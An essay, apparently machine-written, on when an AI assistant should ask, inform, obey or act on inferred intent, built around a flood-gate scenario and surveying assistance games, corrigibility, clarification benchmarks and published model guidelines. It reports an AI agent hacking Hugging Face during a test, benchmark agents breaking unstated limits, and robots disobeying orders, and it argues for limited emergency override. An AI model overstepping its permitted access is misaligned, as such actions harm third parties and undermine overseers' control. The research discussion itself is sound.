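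If the mayor wants the patients safe and doesn't know where the water will go, the full-information view favours leaving the east gate open. So does Shemmer's narrower version, because the assistant can show her the map in a minute. The view that her actual wants have authority is harder to apply, because she wants both the gate closed and the hospital dry, and she can't have both. The assistant can't work out which to put first just by respecting her wants, although respect for her *office* may be a reason to obey her. Whether he may override a mistaken order is a separate question.

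The two views conflict more sharply if she has read the map and chosen to save the market at some risk to the patients. The assistant may believe that a week on the wards would change her mind. It might, but a week with the market traders might move her the other way. He would be predicting a change of mind rather than correcting a belief about the water, and his prediction could easily reflect his own priorities.

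The mayor may also have no settled view for the assistant to discover. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends decision theory to agents who are uncertain about their own values. It proves that, under broad conditions, an agent can expect to gain by refining its values before it acts. If the mayor has never had to weigh the orchid meadow against a row of empty garages, the assistant may be trying to predict an answer she hasn't worked out yet.

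## When should the observer ask, inform, obey or act on its inference?

The mayor's assistant can phone her and tell her about the hospital, so he doesn't have to predict what she would want if she knew. After her first order, he thought there was a 12% chance that she was hostile, and he still didn't know whether she had seen the map. He now tells her that closing the east gate will flood the hospital, and she repeats the order.

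### Informing the mayor before judging her

The figures for an informed mayor now apply. A protective mayor orders the east gate closed 2% of the time, and a hostile mayor does so 90% of the time.

protective: 0.88 × 0.02 ≈ 0.018

hostile: 0.12 × 0.9 = 0.108

probability that she is hostile: 0.108 / (0.018 + 0.108) ≈ 0.86

The same words have a much larger effect than the first time. When there was an even chance that she had seen the map, a hostile mayor was only 2.7 times as likely as a protective one to say "east". Once she knows about the hospital, a hostile mayor is 45 times as likely as a protective one to say it.

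She will probably cancel the order instead. By the assistant's own figures, the chance of this is about 87%, and if she does, the probability that she is hostile falls to about 1%. The hospital also stays dry, and he doesn't have to work out her character.

Asking "Are you sure?" would achieve much less. A mayor who has never seen the map has no reason to doubt her order, so she will say yes and he will learn almost nothing.

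The 86% figure applies only if he is certain that she heard, understood and believed him. Suppose there is a 20% chance that she didn't, in which case she would repeat her order whatever she wanted. The probability that she is hostile is then only 37%. He can easily reduce this doubt by asking her what she thinks will happen to the hospital.

He must also allow for the possibility that the mayor has a good reason he hasn't thought of. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that the hospital is empty and the mayor knows it, and uses the earlier figures for that case, he will be only 51% sure that she is hostile after her second order, and the probability that the hospital is empty will rise to 42%. An assistant who had ruled out any such reason would have stayed at least 86% sure that she was hostile, however often she insisted.

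He can't list every possible reason, but he can ask her for hers. If she says that the patients are at the school, she may be lying, so he should ring the hospital, whose answer doesn't depend on her honesty. Whether anyone is still on the wards matters more than her motives, because any patients there would be in the same danger whether the mayor was kind or cruel. With these figures, there is a 58% chance that someone is still there.

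### Why uncertainty gives a machine a reason to ask

Researchers study this kind of cooperation with *assistance games*, in which a machine serves a person's reward function that only the person knows at the start. In the version that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe, a person and a robot take turns acting in a shared environment. She knows her goal, while the robot knows only which goals are possible and how likely each one was beforehand. The robot watches what she does, updates its probabilities with Bayes' rule, and then acts. They receive the same reward, and both try to maximise:

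expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each step, and γ is the discount factor. She can also choose an action to teach the robot what she wants, like the teachers that Milli and Dragan studied.

Since the robot does well only when she does, it can gain by letting her check its plans, as Hadfield-Menell showed. Suppose the robot is considering an action that is worth either 10 or −30 to her, and thinks there is an 80% chance that it is worth 10. Acting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If she can approve or veto the action, she will allow it only when it is worth 10, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. In general, if u is what the action is worth to her:

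value of letting her decide = E[max(u, 0)] − max(E[u], 0)

E stands for the robot's expected value. The result is never negative if the principal decides correctly and asking has no downside. It is zero if the robot is certain of u, so a robot that is sure of her values has no reason of this kind to consult her.

The value of asking is also zero if the robot is unsure how good the action is but certain that it is good. If it thinks the action might be worth 5 or 10, it expects the person to approve in either case, so the slightest drawback to asking will stop it from doing so. The true value could still be −30. Hadfield-Menell found that this problem can persist in a model where a robot receives orders. The robot can improve on the person's own performance only by sometimes disobeying her. But if its model of her preferences leaves out something she cares about, it may keep choosing worse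 actions however many orders it sees.

The flood-gate story also breaks the assumption in these games that the person knows both her own goal and the state of the world, and so can tell which actions serve that goal. If the assistant asks the mayor "Shall I close the gate?" before he mentions the hospital, she will answer without knowing about it. The standard assistance game gives him a reason to consult her, but not a reason to inform her first.

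### Correcting a robot with one move

A robot can be impossible for a person to correct even when it is uncertain about her goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show this with a person and a robot who have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The person wants either a "wide" shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a "tall" shape, which needs one at the side and one on top.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 20% chance that she wants the wide shape, and assumes that she chooses her moves as if she were building alone. For the wide shape, only the side is a good place for her block. For the tall shape, the side and the top are equally good. When she puts her block at the side, the robot calculates:

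P(wide | side) = 0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

The robot still assigns the tall shape a higher probability, so it puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If she had started with the top, the robot would have put its block at the side and completed the same shape. Whenever the robot's initial probability for the wide shape is below 1/3, no move gets her the wide shape, even if the robot assumes she never makes mistakes.

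Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot assume that the person has anticipated how a simpler, slightly unreliable robot would interpret her. If she wants the tall shape, she should then put her block on top, because that makes her goal unambiguous to that robot. If she wants the wide shape, she should put it at the side, which gives her at least some chance of getting it. Each move then indicates only one goal, so the robot can identify hers from a single block.

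They proved that this strategy is optimal under two conditions. First, every goal must have at least one best signalling move, and no such move can be best for two goals. Second, after making the move, she must still be able to do as well as if the robot had known her goal from the start. They also assumed that she reasons almost perfectly and that her goal is on the robot's list. They tested the method only on the block example.

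They call the resulting robot *corrigible*, meaning that she can steer it to any goal on its list, whatever its initial beliefs. The term usually also includes letting people modify the machine or switch it off.

The robot also depends on her knowing the code. Milli and Dragan had found the same weakness in robots that expect people to teach. If she wants the tall shape but builds as though alone, she will choose the side half the time, and the robot will then complete the wide shape. With the 20% figure above, the new robot builds the right shape 60% of the time for people who build as though alone, and the simpler robot does so 80% of the time. For people who do signal, the new robot is right every time, and the simpler robot is still right 80% of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot at least responds to what people do, so it gives them more control over the result.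 That is an advantage if she gets another turn and can learn from the mistake, but the mayor may have only one chance to keep the hospital dry.

### When is a question worth its cost?

Suppose the assistant hasn't told the mayor about the hospital yet, but is 95% sure that she would still want the east gate closed if she knew. Let the losses be 1,000 for flooding the hospital against her wishes, 20 for leaving the market to flood, and 2 for the delay from a phone call, all invented numbers. The table shows the loss from each choice, assuming that the assistant tells her about the hospital during the call and that her answer is reliable.

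| What he does | Loss if she would want it closed (95%) | Loss if she would not (5%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes the gate | 0 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Leaves it open | 20 | 0 | 19 |
| Tells her and asks | 2 | 2 | 2 |

He should call, although he is already 95% sure of the answer. If p is the probability that she would want the gate closed, a reliable answer is worth its cost when:

cost of asking < the smaller of 20 × p and 1,000 × (1 − p)

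If the call costs 2, this holds for any p between 10% and 99.8%. If he were choosing between two file names and the wrong one would cost only 1, he should pick the likelier name, because the call would cost more than a mistake.

An imperfect answer can still be worth having. If her answer is right 90% of the time, the average loss including the call is about 8.9, well below 19. But if he doesn't mention the hospital and she would say yes in either case, the call adds 2 to his loss and he learns nothing. In a storm the loss from waiting also grows by the minute, so a question may no longer be worth asking an hour later.

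*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to open-ended requests. It defines the value of a question as the best outcome the assistant can expect after hearing the answer, minus the best it can expect now. If someone asks for a picture of a family having breakfast, the assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. The food would usually matter more, but the wood would matter more for a furniture catalogue.

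An assistant rarely knows in advance which missing detail matters most, so one study trained a small language model to predict it. The researchers removed some details from detailed descriptions of images and had the model question a simulated user who knew the full description. The model earned a reward for the share of missing details it recovered. In a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained model helped people match a reference image more closely, with fewer questions and in less time. The participants had the reference image to guide their answers, so their task was easier than that of someone still deciding what she wants.

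### Do AI agents ask when they should?

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Scale AI, tests this on longer jobs. It contains 285 incomplete versions of office, programming and tool-use tasks, made by removing information from the originals. The researchers ran agents on each version to see whether the missing information mattered, because people may think a request is ambiguous when an agent can easily work out what is missing. In some conditions, the agent could question a simulated user who knew what was missing and answered only questions about that.

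The table gives the percentage of the tool-use tasks that each model completed at least once in three attempts. The first three models completed all of the original tasks because Pu and colleagues had selected tasks that these models could complete. Sonnet 4.5 completed 87% of them and Gemini 3 Flash 93%.

| Model | One detail missing | One missing, can ask | Two details missing | Two missing, can ask |
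|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5 | 73.7 | 38.7 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.0 | 71.1 | 43.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.7 | 68.4 | 40.3 | 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.7 | 76.3 | 35.5 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6 | 63.2 | 38.7 | 66.1 |

Being able to ask questions helped every model, but none regained its original score, even with a user who always had the missing information. GPT-5.2 asked too many questions and the Gemini models too few. Pu and colleagues also found that a vague phrase such as "the file" could do more harm than leaving the detail out. Agents often guessed confidently which file the user meant, but they noticed more easily when the detail was missing entirely.

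These models date from 2025. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its context and lets it use tools. The study removed parts of 48 tasks or made those parts ambiguous, and ran the agents 20,160 times in all. The effect depended on what kind of information was unclear.

When the goal was unclear, agents completed the task 57.2 percentage points less often than with full instructions. When the context was unclear, such as which data source to use, they used an average of 66,600 more tokens (the units of text that models process) without succeeding more often. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that kept to the intended limits fell by 73 points. So the agents mostly finished the task, but often by doing something the full instructions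 would have ruled out, such as opening a protected profile.

Some of that fall is due to the benchmark's scoring. An agent fails if it breaks a rule that the task no longer mentions, and even a careful human might not guess every such rule. The result still matters because a user who forgets to state a limit may receive finished work with no sign of a problem.

Huang and colleagues left the agents' questions unanswered and estimated the benefit of an answer by replacing each run in which an agent asked something with the same agent's average result on the fully specified task. By this estimate, answers would let agents complete much of the work they had left unfinished but wouldn't prevent most of the constraint violations. An agent that doesn't know about a limit may never notice that it needs permission, whereas one that doesn't know what result to produce gets stuck and has a reason to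 ask. How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model, so developers may be able to improve this without training a new model.

### Preferences that form during the conversation

Questions can reveal only what the principal has already worked out. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread on the sole. She can't say what depth she wants until somebody explains that it affects where she can walk safely.

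Product features can be divided into three types. A shopper can state her preference about a *search* feature, such as price, as soon as someone asks. For an *experience* feature, she needs to see examples first. For a *credence* feature, such as the choice between two unfamiliar fabrics, she needs an explanation.

To check this, they asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Every participant wanted examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. The same feature could belong to different types for different people. The study was small and counted any stated preference as a success, whether or not it would have lasted.

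Saracay and colleagues then built a shopping benchmark with simulated customers who know only a few of their preferences at first. The AI agent talks with the customer for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items, and the customer picks one using whatever preferences she has formed by then. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 94.3% accurate when it received all the preferences at the start, but only 27.6% accurate when it had to help the customer form them. None of the five models exceeded 56% for clothes, films or books. The agents could usually find suitable items, but they didn't teach the customers enough to recognise the right one. This weakness doesn't show up in tests where the user can answer everything. Agents score better on those tests by asking as much as possible, and GPT-5.2 asked such users a median of nine questions.

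In this benchmark, each customer has a target item from the beginning, so there is always a right answer for her to discover. A real person may have no fixed preference, and the explanation can then influence what she comes to prefer. If the mayor has never thought about the orchid meadow, the assistant can show her photographs of the orchids or of the families who use the garages next to it, and either might lead her to a sincere preference. He should show her both, because showing only one would be choosing for her while appearing to ask.

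### What developers tell their models

AI developers publish rules for how their models should interpret the people they work for. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026) says that Anthropic's model Claude should read a request neither too literally nor too liberally, and should consider its purpose and the person's unstated standards. Claude's three kinds of principal are Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on its models, and the users of those products.

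Operators often don't explain their instructions. Anthropic wants Claude to follow an unusual instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, even an unstated one, but to give less benefit of the doubt as the possible harm increases. Claude therefore has to consider reasons that nobody has mentioned. An assistant following this rule would carry out a strange instruction about parking spaces without asking why, but would want to hear the reason for an instruction to flood a hospital.

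OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), describes the danger that a model will misunderstand its task, for example by deleting a user's files when he asks it to clean up his desktop. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that in August 2026 the company also clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This covers requests that rest on a false belief, like the mayor's.

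OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, and treats the first, faithfulness to human intent, as the foundation. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions are silent. In one of the new examples, described in Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model comparing job offers may use a priority the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets her correct it. This often takes the user less effort than answering a question, because she has to reply only if the assumption is wrong. It would not work at the flood gate, where a correction could come too late.

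OpenAI also limits what models may infer. A user can ask for an answer from a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because it thinks she would like it. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company admits that its current models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. The main new criticism in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is that many of the added examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't show a model what to do in a difficult case. The mayor who knows about the hospital and repeats her order without giving a reason would be a more useful example.

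### Predicting approval and having permission

The two companies agree that understanding what a principal wants doesn't entitle a model to do whatever would achieve it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, which its models should not pursue independently. They should follow a chain of command in which OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. The October version adds clearer guidance on side effects and what counts as authorization.

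Under Anthropic's rules, Claude should avoid high-stakes actions that its principals have forbidden or *would* forbid if asked, so predicting their disapproval can be enough reason not to act. Predicting their approval doesn't replace their permission in the same way. If another AI agent relays an approval it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat it as a report that someone approved the action, and check before doing anything consequential.

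This difference makes sense because a prediction is a belief about the mayor, while permission is something she gives and can refuse, attach conditions to or take back. Even if a man knows that his neighbour would gladly lend him a ladder, he shouldn't break into the neighbour's shed to get it. The neighbour may have promised it to somebody else, or may want people to ask.

Acting on predicted approval also selects for mistakes. Suppose the assistant thinks of a hundred things the mayor hasn't requested, and does only those he is almost certain she would like. He will overestimate how much she would like some of them, and those are more likely to pass his test, so the actions he takes will go wrong more often than his confidence suggests. If he asks her first, she can catch the errors before he acts.

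Other people rely on permission too. An engineer working in the flood channel needs to know that the gates won't move until someone with authority orders it. She can check the orders but not the assistant's beliefs about the mayor. CNA connects the new Spec with public concern about an OpenAI agent that hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Even if that agent had correctly understood that its developers wanted a good test result, they could not have given it permission to break into another company's systems.

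The same limit applies to the mayor. If the law doesn't allow her to flood an occupied hospital, her assistant has no authority to help her do it, even if he has perfect evidence that she wants to. And as the old standing order about the river showed, a valid order doesn't prove that she would want him to carry it out tonight.

Sometimes there is no time to ask. If the phone lines are down and the water is approaching the wards, the assistant may be justified in leaving the gate open on his own judgement, much as a doctor treats an unconscious patient without waiting for consent. The case for doing so is strongest when he can't reach anyone, delay would cause serious harm, and he can reverse what he does. He should tell the mayor as soon as the lines are working.

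### Following the norms of a role

One response to this uncertainty is to stop treating the principal's preferences as the final standard. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on these norms.

They have several objections to using preferences. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and these preferences change with time and situation, so it isn't clear which ones a machine should satisfy. Someone may also hold values that she can't measure on a single scale, but a reward function would force her to. Even a perfectly inferred preference may be one that nobody should help satisfy. They accept that learning a reward function can work for narrow tasks in which people are willing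 to trade one value off against another. Choosing a route to avoid traffic might be such a task, but running a town during a flood is not.

The table compares four policies the assistant could follow at the flood gate. In the second column, the mayor means well and doesn't know about the hospital. In the third, the patients are at the school, and closing the gate protects them.

| What the assistant does | She doesn't know | Patients are at the school | She is hostile |
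|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys at once | Hospital floods | School stays dry | Hospital floods |
| Infers that she doesn't know, and leaves the gate open | Hospital stays dry | School floods | Hospital stays dry |
| Tells her about the hospital, then obeys | Hospital stays dry | School stays dry | Hospital floods |
| Tells her, and closes the gate only if she still wants it closed and the hospital confirms that it is empty | Hospital stays dry | School stays dry | Hospital stays dry |

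If the assistant simply obeys, everyone knows what he will do, and he doesn't need to have thought of the right explanation. But every mistake the mayor makes then reaches the patients. If he acts only on his inference, he can correct her mistakes, but he fails when she knows something he doesn't.

A town could write down the last policy as a norm before any storm, and the policy protects the patients without requiring the assistant to decide what kind of person the mayor is. It also gives weight to interests that an inference about the mayor's values might ignore. Patients could help write the rules for the gates, even though they are not the assistant's principals.

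The policy has drawbacks. It takes two phone calls, and if nobody answers at the hospital because everyone has left, the assistant may wait while the school floods. If the people who wrote the rule never imagined this situation, he would face the original problem again, except that he would be inferring what a committee would have wanted instead of what the mayor would. The market traders and the patients may also find it hard to agree, since they have different reasons to care about the gates. Tan and colleagues present their proposal as a research agenda and don't claim to have a decisive argument for it.

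Norms for a role can't replace inference entirely, because a good assistant has to understand what people are asking for. But they can determine how much depends on his understanding. If the norms let him fetch a map, suggest another gate or ring the hospital on a guess, a wrong guess wastes a few minutes. If they require the mayor's informed order and an empty building before he closes the gate, the patients will be safe even if he is badly wrong about her.
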